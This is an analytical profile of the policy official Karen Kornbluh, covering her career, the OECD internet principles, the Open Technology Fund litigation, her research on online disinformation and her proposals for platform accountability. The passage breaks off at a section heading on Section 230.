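# Karen Kornbluh on AI, Platforms and Democratic Resilience

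## Karen Kornbluh's career and the case for an open internet

Karen Kornbluh (born 1963) is an American policy official and writer on how democracies should govern the internet and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. She worked on technology policy in the Clinton, Obama and Biden administrations and argued about it from think tanks in between. Her main argument is that governments chose the rules that made the internet open, and that democracies have suffered because those governments did not keep the rules up to date.

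Kornbluh started as an economist at Townsend-Greenspan, a forecasting firm, and then advised US manufacturers on strategy. From 1994 to 1997 she held several posts at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications and broadcasting, and she later became deputy chief of staff at the Treasury. Barack Obama made her his policy director in 2004, the year he won his Senate seat. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank for transatlantic cooperation, credits her with writing his 2008 platform. From August 2009 to June 2012 she was US ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based body through which mostly wealthy democracies agree economic standards. She has also been an executive vice president at Nielsen, the audience-data company, where she led work on privacy and public affairs, and a senior fellow at the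 Council on Foreign Relations. In November 2018 she took over the German Marshall Fund's technology programme. There she and the law professor Ellen Goodman wrote a 2020 roadmap for regulating platforms, meaning services such as Facebook or YouTube that carry other people's content and rank it by algorithm.

Under President Biden, Kornbluh was principal deputy chief technology officer at the White House and director of its National AI Office, where, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*, she led the implementation of his executive order on AI. She left in January 2025. According to her Columbia SIPA faculty page, *Karen Kornbluh*, she is now an adjunct professor at Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs, a visiting fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital-rights group), and a senior advisor at the Milken Institute (an economic think tank).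 The Milken Institute's *Karen Kornbluh* lists her field there as emerging technology and "GeoEconomics".

### The settlement of the 1990s

Kornbluh joined the FCC just as the internet was reaching American homes. The rules that officials and Congress settled on over the next few years are the background to everything she has written since.

The best known is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post. If someone defames a neighbour on a message board, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not the company that runs the board. The company may also delete posts it dislikes without becoming liable for the ones it leaves up. Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims, among other exceptions. For copyright, a separate US rule protects companies that take down infringing material once somebody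 notifies them.

With companies mostly shielded from liability, the government relied on self-regulation. Companies wrote their own rules on privacy and acceptable content, and officials expected competition to punish companies with bad rules. For the internet's shared infrastructure, the government backed multi-stakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments negotiate rules and no government dictates them. Under this model, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages domain names and the Internet Engineering Task Force develops technical standards.

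Regulators were much stricter with the telephone companies, whose lines carried the traffic. The FCC spared internet providers such as AOL the charges that long-distance carriers had to pay, and for a few years it opened the regional phone companies to competition. In 1997 Kornbluh helped the United States negotiate a World Trade Organization agreement in which 67 countries accepted "procompetitive regulatory principles" for telecommunications. Describing the settlement as plain deregulation is incomplete, because it was permissive towards online services but quite interventionist towards the networks they ran on.

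### The OECD principles of 2011

By 2011 American officials were worried about losing the argument for an open internet abroad. Iran had announced plans to cut off its internet services from the rest of the world, and some governments wanted top-down international control. Kornbluh and Danny Weitzner, a White House technology official, set out the American case in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Agreement Reached on Internet Policymaking Principles* (2011). They warned that such moves would break the internet into national pieces, and they praised the framework of the 1990s as "elegant in its restraint".

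A high-level meeting in Paris on 28 and 29 June 2011 produced a communiqué, and on 13 December the OECD Council adopted its fourteen principles as a formal Recommendation. Under the first four, information should flow freely between countries, the internet should stay decentralised, high-speed lines should have investment and competition, and firms should be able to sell services across borders. Under another four, governments should involve all stakeholders, encourage voluntary codes of conduct, base policy on reliable public data, and follow transparent and fair processes. The other six cover privacy, users' control over what they receive and disclose, innovation, limits on the liability of intermediaries (the companies that carry or host other people's material), security, and law enforcement.

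The codes of conduct were to be voluntary, but a public authority could enforce them where appropriate. Companies and other participants would draft them together, and if nobody came forward, governments were to consider other options. The signatories were wary of formal international regulation. They wrote that the internet had connected the world without such a regime and that creating one could put the internet's growth at risk.

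The principles do not bind states; the Council only "recommends" that members "take account of" them. According to a press summary in the Benton Institute's *OECD Calls on Members to Defend Internet Freedoms*, the guidelines are meant to work by persuasion, though the OECD would also include them among its criteria for judging candidates for membership.

There is decent evidence that Kornbluh led the American side of this work. A notice for a January 2012 Brookings Institution event, in the Benton Institute's *Principles of Internet Governance*, credits her with leading the US effort. Kornbluh (2012), in *OECD Adopts Recommendation for Internet Policy Making Principles*, traced the Recommendation to a "U.S.-initiated" meeting. In a statement published by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) on the day of the communiqué, she already named a formal Recommendation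 as the next step. Later biographies go further, saying she spearheaded the first "global" principles, but only 34 member countries and Egypt agreed to the text. The OECD's separate AI Principles date from 2019, seven years after she left Paris, and her Columbia and Milken biographies do not mention them.

The multi-stakeholder process also failed to win the support of civil society, one of its main stakeholders. CSISAC (2011), the council that represents civil society groups at the OECD, spent two weeks negotiating the draft and then refused to endorse it. Governments reopened the talks, but the council refused again.

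Copyright was the main obstacle. The communiqué described limits on liability as, among other things, an incentive for intermediaries to cooperate, and it invited governments to work out when intermediaries might help rights holders. The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), a digital-rights group and a member of the council, saw this as a bargain in which companies keep their protection if they police their users. A provider worried about losing that protection might then filter websites, or disconnect customers repeatedly accused of copying, without waiting for a court ruling. CSISAC also objected that references to "lawful" content left open who would decide what was lawful, that the text omitted net neutrality (the rule that providers must not discriminate between kinds of traffic), and that late changes had arrived too fast to review.

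The text did not require filtering, and the same passage called for fair process and respect for fundamental rights, so the EFF was objecting to what governments could do under it. But a trade journalist, in Intellectual Property Watch's *OECD Holds Ground on Strong IP Internet Policy Principles* (2011), also found the communiqué slanted toward enforcing intellectual property. Kornbluh and Weitzner acknowledged the refusal in their post and promised to keep looking for common ground, but the communiqué still records agreement among "governments, private sector stakeholders and civil society".

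The December Recommendation was better received. It lists only the fourteen headings and attaches the communiqué "for information purposes", and CSISAC (2011) welcomed it, chiefly for its promise of inclusive decision-making. The disputed passages still mattered, because members are to read the principles "as explained in the Communiqué". In a second post, the EFF said that many of the principles matched its own values. It also pointed out that some US lawmakers were pushing bills that would subvert them, so persuasion had not yet worked on the government that had called the meeting.

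### "The Internet's Lost Promise"

Seven years later, Kornbluh concluded that the settlement had stopped working. She argued this in *The Internet's Lost Promise*, an essay in the September/October 2018 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. She later updated the essay as the German Marshall Fund's *The End of Techno-Utopianism*, for a volume on the legacy of 1989.

Kornbluh begins with the government's role in creating the internet, which the popular story of young founders inventing it in garages leaves out. In her account, the Pentagon built the first network, public money supported the inventors of the Internet Protocol and the World Wide Web, and regulators then forced open the telephone market. Section 230 and the multi-stakeholder bodies completed the framework. She argues that the internet's openness came partly from its design, but that policy preserved it.

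Early internet users wrote to each other directly, and email was the main attraction. Today a few large platforms act as intermediaries and choose what each person sees. They earn more from advertising when people stay longer and advertisers can target them more precisely, so they have a strong incentive to collect personal data and feed it to their algorithms. Daily life and news also moved online, and the business model of print journalism collapsed. In a 2017 survey that Kornbluh cites, Americans reported spending an average of 24 hours a week online.

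Kornbluh next faults government for its inaction on online news. When radio arrived, Congress passed laws in 1927 and 1934 requiring broadcasters to serve the public interest in return for their licences. After the Second World War, a commission under Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, examined the duties of the press. A 1967 report on educational television led to public broadcasting within the year. Online news set off no comparable debate, Kornbluh writes, because policymakers treated the internet as "a special realm that did not need regulation".

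Authoritarian governments took advantage, learning to block, watch and flood the network that had seemed to favour dissidents during the Arab Spring. Freedom House, which tracks political rights, found in 2017 that internet freedom had fallen for the seventh year running. Others, above all Russia, used the platforms' own advertising and targeting systems to run disinformation campaigns (organised efforts to deceive people for political ends) inside democracies. Nobody in Washington was responsible for stopping them. The Federal Trade Commission lacked the staff and the powers. When Congress passed the 2010 financial reform law, it dropped a clause that would have let the agency write rules. The Federal Election Commission had deadlocked in 2014 over whether to require transparency in online political advertising.

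Her remedy is "intervention on behalf of openness", which she presents as a return to the founding approach. She wants Congress to extend television's disclosure rules to online political advertisements through the Honest Ads Act, a bipartisan 2017 bill. She wants platforms to verify the donors behind political advertisers and publish their names, remove fake accounts, label bots, and explain how they moderate content. Borrowing from European privacy law, she would bar companies from using data on people's political views to target political advertising without their express permission, and let users take their data to a rival service. She would change Section 230 only narrowly, removing a platform's immunity if it left up content that threatens or intentionally incites physical violence. Abroad, she wants Washington to properly fund the State Department's centre against foreign propaganda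 and build international support for its approach.

Kornbluh's diagnosis is coherent, but the historical precedent is weaker. In 2011 she admired the early framework for its restraint, and in 2018 she called the idea that the internet needs no regulation part of a "mythical, libertarian origin story". Both descriptions can be true, since officials held back from regulating online services but intervened against phone companies. That makes the 1990s a limited model for her proposals, however. The old interventions opened up the phone market and lifted burdens from online services. Most of the new ones would place duties on online services, and only the right to move one's data looks like the earlier competition policy. Broadcasting law is a closer match, but Congress could attach conditions to broadcasters because they needed licences to use the public airwaves, and websites don't need licences.

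Some critics reject the original settlement itself. The American Prospect (2019) traced monopoly, surveillance and disinformation to decisions to ignore the lessons of the past and leave private power unregulated. Kornbluh agrees that policy produced these problems, but she blames the failure to update the rules rather than the original choices. Her own account partly supports the magazine's view. By her telling, the phone companies stayed open to competition only "for a few years at least", and she describes no equivalent measure for the platforms, where the concentration she complains of later appeared. In her favor, innovation and free expression grew under the early rules, and there is no way to test what would have happened under stricter ones.

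Finally, she claims that only the United States can lead the repair, because it wrote the early rules and is home to many of the largest companies. In the updated version, she added that the European Union had begun to develop its own policies, but she kept her conclusion.

### The Open Technology Fund

Reliance on Washington soon caused trouble for Kornbluh personally. In the 2018 essay she had urged the government to keep supporting tools that help dissidents get online, through the federal agency that oversees Voice of America and other broadcasters. She had joined the agency's board in 2014. The agency, later renamed the US Agency for Global Media, passed money from Congress to the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit incorporated in 2019 whose board Kornbluh chaired. WHQR (2020) reported that the fund had helped pay for Tor, which lets people browse without revealing their identity or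 location, and for the encrypted messaging app Signal.

Michael Pack, an appointee of President Trump, became the agency's chief executive in June 2020. On 17 June, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Open Technology Fund v. Pack* (2020), he removed the heads and directors of four organisations that the agency funded: the fund, Radio Free Europe, Radio Free Asia and the Middle East Broadcasting Networks. He then installed new directors. The fund sued, and its *Brief for Appellants* (Gupta, Beck and Romer-Friedman, 2020) lists Kornbluh as a plaintiff along with Ryan Crocker, Ben Scott and Michael Kempner.

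A statute gave the agency's chief executive power over the boards of certain broadcasters, and Pack's side argued that either this power or the fund's own bylaws covered the fund too. The district judge rejected that reading of the statute but still refused an injunction. On 21 July, in the D.C. Circuit's *Open Technology Fund, et al. v. Michael Pack* (2020), three appeal judges granted one. They reasoned that the fund was not a broadcaster, that the statute did not mention it, and that the bylaws seemed only to refer back to powers Pack did not have. They also found that his actions had made partner organisations fear for their safety, and that the fund could not work properly with two rival boards. Their order barred the government from replacing the fund's officers or directors during the appeal. The judges were assessing who would probably win, so their ruling did not finally settle the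 question.

A local court went further in October. In a separate case brought by the District of Columbia's attorney general, who oversees charities there, Judge Shana Frost Matini ruled that Pack's removal of the original directors was unlawful. The order in the D.C. Superior Court's *District of Columbia v. Open Technology Fund* (2020) records that nobody opposed the attorney general's motion. Kornbluh told VOA that the ruling confirmed Pack had no authority to replace the board, and she hoped it would help free the fund's money, which was the more pressing problem. The fund's president, Laura Cunningham, said the agency was withholding nearly $20 million and had forced a halt to more than 80% of current projects, as KAZU (2020) reported.

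Funding was in dispute again in 2025, this time in a suit the fund brought alone. Kornbluh's current biographies describe her as a former chair. On 15 March 2025 Kari Lake, then running the agency, terminated the fund's grant. She reversed the decision shortly before a court hearing, but the agency then withheld the payments for April, May and June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake*. Judge Royce Lamberth ordered payment in June and again in November. On 26 March 2026 he ruled for the fund outright, holding that the agency had violated administrative procedure law. Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026) puts the amount at stake at $43.5 million.

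In July 2026 both sides told the court that the fund had received its 2025 appropriation, and at the end of that month the court had only to enter final judgment. The fund still depends on Congress for money each year. In *Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund*, Luke Hogg of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, asks legislators for at least $60 million for 2027.

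## How she thinks online disinformation damages democracy

In her 2018 essay, Kornbluh blamed outdated rules for leaving democracies open to manipulation. *Safeguarding Digital Democracy* (Kornbluh and Goodman, 2020) explains in detail how that manipulation works. It focuses mostly on the United States and covers the whole information ecosystem, meaning the news outlets, platforms, users and rules that together determine what information reaches citizens.

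Kornbluh argues that self-government requires citizens to have reliable information and a way to argue without violence. They must also be able to form new alliances, because democracy depends on coalitions that change. People who believe the other side threatens their existence will not bargain with it. Disinformation can therefore do harm by misleading people about facts or by driving them into "fixed tribes", which a campaign can do even with true messages.

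Kornbluh treats platforms as successors to the press. American broadcasters must name the sponsors of political advertisements and keep public files on who paid. Newspapers adopted bylines, mastheads and separate opinion pages, which helped readers judge what they were reading. A social media feed removes most of these signals, so an invented story looks much like a reported one. Advertising money also moved to the platforms. Google and Facebook had 58% of the online advertising market, and more than 1,800 local print outlets had closed since 2004.

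An algorithm replaced the editor. It ranks posts by the comments, likes and shares they are likely to attract, regardless of accuracy. *Bringing Truth to the Internet*, an earlier essay by Kornbluh and Goodman, gives the example of a false headline that described the man behind an attack in Toronto as "angry and Middle Eastern", which drew far more clicks than an accurate one describing him as white. Anyone who can organise or fake some early engagement can get the algorithm to spread a post further. People also tend to find a false statement more believable each time they see it.

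This is why they blame design more than individual false posts. Deleting a post leaves in place the ranking, fake accounts and hidden funding that spread it, and makes a company or a government the judge of acceptable speech. In the 2019 essay, they called this treating a symptom and ignoring the disease.

### The five tools

Kornbluh and Goodman describe five tools that disinformation campaigns use. They call one the "Trojan horse" outlet, a site that looks like a news organisation but hides its agenda and sponsors and skips verification and corrections. They cite a count of at least 450 partisan sites posing as local news. Satire can also end up misleading people. A French satirical site claimed that the climate activist Greta Thunberg was a granddaughter of the billionaire George Soros. Facebook users shared the article 14,503 times, and it became central to a conspiracy theory about the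 two.

Personalised political advertising lets a campaign show a message to a small group without opponents or journalists noticing. In 2016, Secure America Now showed some North Carolina users mock travel videos depicting Paris and Berlin under sharia law. As a charity, the group could keep its donors secret, and the watchdog OpenSecrets traced the money to the investor Robert Mercer only because the group's accountants made a mistake.

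The report gives two figures for spending on such advertising in 2020, over $1.6 billion on one page and over $1 billion on the next, and describes each as three times the 2016 level. It cites CBS News for the lower figure, which is consistent with the $1.34 billion forecast in eMarketer's *Digital Political Advertising to Cross $1 Billion Mark for 2019/2020 Cycle*. However, that forecast covers all digital political advertising, however broadly targeted. The report cites no source for the higher figure, which may come from two other firms' $1.6 billion forecast for digital video alone, also reported by eMarketer. Neither figure shows how much of the advertising was deceptive.

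Networks of amplifiers make an item look popular. They include bots (automated accounts), paid trolls, influencers and sincere volunteers. On "Trumptrains", for example, supporters of Donald Trump posted lists of accounts whose owners agreed to follow and retweet one another. Platforms can ban fake accounts, but it is much harder to write a rule against real people who coordinate to say what they believe.

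Fake grassroots groups imitate a movement. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a page called "Blacktivist" that drew 11.2 million engagements. More than 62,000 users signed up for 129 events that Russian trolls organised around the 2016 election. Kornbluh and Goodman worried that this activity was moving into private groups and encrypted messages, where moderators and researchers see little of it.

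Disinformation campaigns exploit the platforms' inconsistent, secret moderation. When the activist group Judicial Watch made a false claim about voter fraud in Iowa in 2020, Facebook carried a correction but Twitter did not. Outsiders also cannot easily check how the companies apply their rules. Facebook announced in April 2018 that it would share traffic data with researchers, but they did not get access until February 2020.

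### From a partisan site to the mainstream press

To show how the tools combine, Kornbluh and Goodman describe a story that gives a false name for a mass shooter. It starts on a highly partisan site. Organised amplifiers share it, an influencer tweets it, and it spreads on social media until it trends. Mainstream outlets then cover it as news. Their 2019 essay had included a final step, in which the coverage validates the claim and sends it back online with more authority.

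They offer the example as an illustration and cite no actual case. It is still important to their argument, because they concede that traditional media still mattered more than social media to political debate in 2016. If so, much of the damage depends on false stories spreading from one to the other.

Later research suggests that stories move from unreliable to reliable websites less easily than the example implies. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) traced stories across both kinds of site and found that reliable sites were reluctant to report stories spread mainly by unreliable ones. Unreliable sites took 75% of their borrowed stories from each other. But when reliable sites did report stories spread mainly by unreliable sites, they got 44% of their material from those sites, compared with less than 10% across all stories.

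*Bulldozing the Public Square*, an essay Kornbluh wrote alone later in 2020, describes a better-documented case. Facebook users viewed a video promoting hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19, hosted by Breitbart, more than 14 million times in 12 hours before the platforms took it down. But President Trump was one of the people who spread it, and he posted under his own name. Hidden sponsors and fake accounts don't explain much of the video's spread, although engagement ranking might.

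### What the engagement counts show

Kornbluh's programme used NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, and NewsWhip, which tracks activity on social media, to try to measure the problem. The main text of the 2020 report states that eight of the ten most engaged-with outlets that repeatedly share false content were running coronavirus stories, but a box on the same page states that the eight were running disinformation about the coronavirus.

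The difference matters because almost any news site would have passed the first test in March 2020. Engagement with coronavirus articles on all news and information sites rose 1,023% from February to March, according to NewsGuard's *Major Republican and Democratic campaign organizations are using shady “news” sites*. The second version would be real evidence, but the only support offered for it is two headlines, one about Chinese herbs and one calling the virus a punishment from God.

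The German Marshall Fund's *New Study by Digital New Deal Finds Engagement with Deceptive Outlets Higher* reported a larger study in October 2020. The researchers used NewsGuard's ratings to identify 396 "False Content Producers", sites that repeatedly published provably false material, and 325 "Manipulators", sites that distorted or failed to support their claims but did not meet the first definition. They counted likes, comments and shares on Facebook posts linking to these sites. The programme kept updating the count, and the results changed quickly.

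| Change in Facebook interactions since 2016 | False Content Producers | Manipulators | All US-based sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2020 | +102% | +293% | — |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | +21% | +165% | +75% |
| Second quarter of 2021 | −72% | +59% | roughly unchanged |

When the first figures came out, Kornbluh told ABC News that disinformation sites were growing faster than engagement overall, according to Thorbecke (2020), *More people engage with verifiably false news outlets on Facebook now*. By the end of that year, this was true only of the Manipulators. The fourth-quarter figures in the German Marshall Fund's *Social Media Engagement with Deceptive Sites Reached Record Highs in 2020* show False Content Producers growing more slowly than American websites in general. By mid-2021, False Content Producers drew 1% of interactions, while Manipulators had a record share of more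 than a fifth, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Engagement with False Content Producers Plummeted on Twitter and Facebook*.

So the case that things were getting worse rests on the Manipulators, the largest of which in 2020 was Fox News. Fox is an odd fit for the label "Trojan horse", since the German Marshall Fund itself noted that it discloses its ownership and corrects errors. A network of over 1,200 sites posing as local news fits far better, but it had so little presence on social media that it barely affected the totals.

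Facebook objected to the whole method. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Axios, in *Engagement with untrustworthy Facebook content doubles since 2016* (2020), that engagement does not capture what most users experience. He had a point, and the programme later acknowledged that interactions do not measure how many people saw something. An angry comment also counts the same as an approving share. The method counts every article from a listed site, true or false, so a Fox Business report that Florida's governor had banned "vaccine passports" added 207,000 interactions. Because the researchers applied ratings from September 2020 to earlier years, they may have missed outlets that did well in 2016 and then closed, which would exaggerate the growth. The figures also do not measure whether anyone believed what they read. In Kornbluh's defence, her programme used the data outsiders could get, while the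 companies held better data.

The counts give some support to her emphasis on design. Around the 2020 election, Twitter made users take extra steps before sharing. When it dropped some of these steps on 11 November, verified accounts suddenly shared more content from False Content Producers, though claims of election fraud were also widespread that month. A much larger change followed the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, when Twitter suspended Trump and other prominent users. Verified accounts' shares of links to deceptive sites fell 60% in one quarter, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Engagement with Deceptive Sites on Facebook and Twitter Dropped* (2021). Kornbluh credited the platforms' actions, The Hill reported in *Engagement with disinformation on Twitter, Facebook dropped in 2021*, though fading interest in the election probably contributed. Suspending a few prominent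 repeat offenders differs from deleting individual posts, but it is not a design change.

### Whether feeds change minds

Most people see little outright false news, with exposure concentrated in a small minority. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French paper, collects the main measurements. Moore and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,151 Americans around the 2020 election and found that 26.2% visited a false-news site. Zhou and colleagues found that 1% of the 140,000 people in their 2018 data accounted for 65.3% of visits to such sites' pages. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues traced 80% of false news on Twitter in 2020 to 0.3% of users, whose tweets reached 5.2% of registered voters on the platform.

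This fits Kornbluh's view that a few sources spread most of the disinformation and that platforms could slow them down, but it fits less well with the idea that disinformation misleads citizens in general.

Kornbluh's argument requires that the design of feeds affects both what people see and what they think, and the effect on what they think is harder to establish. During the 2020 election, researchers altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, summarises two of the experiments. Nyhan and colleagues showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and Guess and colleagues showed them less reshared content. Neither change reduced polarised opinions. Switching off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes either, according to Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right*. The experiments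 did confirm that ranking strongly shapes what people see and engage with.

More recent results are more favourable to her argument. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes field experiments in which researchers moved hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up or down people's feeds. Moving the posts up increased dislike of the other party, and moving them down reduced it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers tested five alternative rankings against the platforms' own and found significant effects on three of ten planned outcomes: polarisation, positive user experiences and time spent on the platform. Political knowledge and support for partisan violence were among the outcomes that did not change significantly. The paper's title refers to reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing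 Engagement", so the conflict between profit and democratic health may be milder than Kornbluh supposes.

The best counterevidence to the null results from 2020 comes from X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. They report that switching the algorithm on moved opinion in a conservative direction, making users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

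That asymmetry affects how to read the Facebook results. As Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out, the earlier experiments could not show whether the algorithm had shaped people's views before they began. If it had, switching it off during an experiment might not undo the effect. Such experiments also change only the participants' feeds, so they cannot show what happens when politicians and publishers adapt to what the ranking promotes.

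Still, these studies tested ranking, and none isolated organised deception. They make it more plausible that platform design affects politics, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from disinformation campaigns. In *Democracy After Truth*, Karpf (2024) also criticised the journalist Steven Brill for writing as if things were basically fine until the platforms came along. This criticism applies less to Kornbluh, because she and Goodman had noted in 2019 that radio "shock jocks" and opinion-led cable news emerged as older media rules weakened. But if those came first, it is hard to work out how much of the blame belongs to the platforms.

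Kornbluh could also argue that a small, committed audience is enough to do serious harm. She told Axios, in *Scoop* (2021), that the Capitol attack showed why platforms' incentives had to change. In her essay the year before, she pointed to a Facebook event that called armed citizens to Kenosha, Wisconsin. Despite 455 reports, the event stayed online until after people had been shot there. She did not show that the gunman had seen it.

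## Her proposals for making platforms accountable

Kornbluh and Goodman blame design more than individual posts, so their 2020 roadmap proposes regulating "practices, not content", meaning how platforms operate rather than which statements they allow. Under this principle, a rule could require a platform to name the sponsor of an advertisement, but not to delete false advertisements.

The roadmap's three parts would extend offline protections to platforms, fund journalism and public information, and make platforms accountable to outsiders for how they run their services.

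### Offline rules for platforms

Kornbluh and Goodman object to dark patterns, designs that manipulate users, such as a cookie notice whose only alternative to accepting is "learn more". They want light patterns, which inform users and give them real choices. Platforms would tell users when someone had altered a video, verify accounts while still letting people post anonymously, and show an expert credibility rating beside anything that looks like news. An article would count as news in a feed only if its source checked its facts and disclosed its funding and editorial control.

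They also want friction, meaning small obstacles that slow sharing. Tracking, ad targeting and algorithmic recommendations would stay off unless a user turned them on, and feeds would follow date order or the user's chosen interests. This is probably the most radical item in the plan, because platforms make their money from tracking, targeting and recommendations.

The Honest Ads Act would make platforms with at least 50 million monthly users disclose each political advertisement's target audience, views, dates, price and purchaser. Kornbluh and Goodman would add the sponsor checks from her 2018 essay, which are like those banks run on their customers. Under these checks, Secure America Now would have had to name its funders before running its mock travel videos. Kornbluh and Goodman also discuss limiting how narrowly campaigns can target voters, but concede that this could hurt small campaigns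 that rely on targeting to raise money. To compensate, platforms would offer candidates advertising space at the lowest price.

Kornbluh had defended such checks on 29 November 2018, at a briefing for the Helsinki Commission (formally the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe), a US government agency that monitors human rights commitments. She argued that the Supreme Court has usually valued transparency in political speech, according to the published record, *Lies, Bots, and Social Media* (2019). Another speaker, Matt Chessen of the State Department, doubted that information alone would help. He pointed out that the United States has an obesity epidemic even though its food packaging carries plenty of data. He thought many people consume disinformation because it suits their identity.

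Despite Chessen's objection, Kornbluh and Goodman later called their own labels "nutrition labels." They cite a 2019 study by Antino Kim, Patricia Moravec and Alan Dennis, in which expert ratings built into the display had the strongest effect on beliefs about false content. The objection applies less to friction and default settings, which work even if nobody reads a label.

### Money for news

Kornbluh and Goodman propose a tax on platforms' advertising revenue to pay for local reporting, fact-checking, voting information and media literacy. The tax would also make advertising based on personal data less profitable. An independent non-profit could distribute the money, modelled on the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which funded American public television and radio. Alternatively, citizens could receive vouchers to spend on outlets they chose. Kornbluh and Goodman call the result a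 "PBS of the Internet", which would also fund search tools, cloud infrastructure and ways of selecting posts that do not depend on advertisers.

Someone would still have to decide which outlets qualify. Kornbluh and Goodman suggest requiring a code of journalistic practice, possibly with help from raters such as NewsGuard, whose data Kornbluh's own programme used.

*Civic Information Architecture* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that the Trump administration rescinded over $1 billion in public media funding in July 2025 and that the Corporation, the institution they wanted to copy, shut down the following January. A dedicated tax might protect a new body from yearly budget fights, though Congress could also repeal the tax.

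Australia and Canada have instead tried to make platforms pay news organisations directly. Scholars cited by Zuckerman estimate that Australia's scheme will move about A$200 million a year to journalism, but Meta responded to Canada's 2023 law by blocking news there. A general advertising tax would be harder to avoid because platforms would owe it whether or not they carried news.

### The code and the agency

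Kornbluh and Goodman argue that no single body can hold platforms accountable, so they propose dividing the work among several. Companies focus on the market, agencies move slowly, civil society lacks money and data, and courts step in after the harm is done and give companies little guidance beforehand.

Platforms and civil society groups would write a shared code of conduct. It would explain how to carry out the rules on labels, advertising and data, and set common standards for fact-checking, appeals and experiments on users. Platforms would open their records to researchers, watchdogs or a government agency, while protecting users' privacy. The records would cover policy changes, moderation decisions, traffic and the disinformation campaigns that platforms had taken down. Kornbluh compares these records to an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators use to work out why a plane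 crashed.

A new Digital Democracy Agency, or an existing regulator with enough authority, would make sure that platforms wrote the code of conduct, shared the data and kept their commitments. It could publish results, collect complaints from the public and shame offenders, but it could not rule on content or prescribe technology. As a stronger sanction, Congress could reserve Section 230's protection for platforms that enforce the code. Letting users move their contacts to a rival service, or communicate across services, would make it easier to leave a bad platform.

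If a partisan site named the wrong man as a mass shooter, the site could still publish the story, but platforms would not present it as news unless the site met the disclosure and fact-checking standards. Platforms would label or remove the bots that shared it. Fewer users would see it just because it was attracting comments, so organised groups would gain less by amplifying it. Fact-checkers would have to review it within an agreed time, and platforms would apply standard penalties if the fact-checkers found it false. Researchers could then trace its spread, and the agency could check whether each platform had followed the code.

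The plan would do less about sincere believers who share the story or an unpaid influencer who tweets it. It would do nothing about a television producer's decision to cover the story, which brings it to the widest audience.

The wrongly accused man could sue the site for defamation, and he could also sue a platform that had lost its immunity by ignoring the code. But most disinformation has no such victim. If a stranger posts that vaccines are dangerous, normally nobody can sue, and Kornbluh and Goodman note that the law creates no general liability for disinformation. The threat of losing immunity would therefore work indirectly, by exposing a platform to lawsuits over other posts. The incentive would be powerful but poorly targeted, because a company that failed to label bots might end up in court over a restaurant review.

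### Where practices become content

Advertising disclosure, data access and portability are clearly practices, but other parts of the code involve judgements about content, even if experts make them. Under the code, search results should not favour vaccine misinformation or climate disinformation, and recommendations should favour more credible sources. Platforms should also promote independent news outlets that follow journalistic standards. Bodies such as the World Health Organization would guide the definition of sound science, and civil and human rights groups would define hate groups.

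Kornbluh and Goodman reply that the First Amendment restricts the government, so private companies can agree to standards that Congress could not impose, which is why they put these items in the code. But the government would also back the code. If a platform could lose its legal protection for ranking a vaccine sceptic too high, the government would be doing indirectly what it is not allowed to do directly. The roadmap does not separate enforceable rules from voluntary ones in a way that prevents this. They could avoid much of the problem by making only the rules on disclosure, data and appeals enforceable, and leaving the rest voluntary.

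Senators raised the same worry when Kornbluh testified to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on 28 October 2021 (transcript in the committee's *Social Media Platforms and the Amplification of Domestic Extremism*, 2022). Rob Portman, the senior Republican, feared that platforms would filter out peaceful political views. Kornbluh agreed that the government must not decide what is true, and said rules on design and transparency would support free speech. Ron Johnson, another Republican, later asked who could be an "unbiased arbiter of truth" and answered that nobody could.

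Kornbluh's reply works well for advertising disclosure. It works less well for the "circuit breaker" she proposed at the same hearing, which would pause the viral spread of sensitive posts while people reviewed them. Somebody would have to choose the subject areas "with high harm potential" where she would use it.

The courts have not settled how far government may regulate platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to Florida and Texas laws on content moderation back to the lower courts. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated a platform's curation of its main feed as protected expression, which would make many government rules on ranking harder to defend. But the opinion did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected, and the engagement ranking Kornbluh criticises is close to that kind of feed.

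Politicians could also misuse the agency. Kornbluh and Goodman anticipated slow rulemaking and industry influence, and proposed public records of staff meetings and limits on lobbying by former employees. Those safeguards would not stop a president's appointee from targeting critics. Zuckerman recounts that in 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, hinted that ABC stations could lose their licences if they kept carrying the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's show. Control over Section 230 protection could give an agency similar leverage over platforms.

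### Section 230 and her testimony

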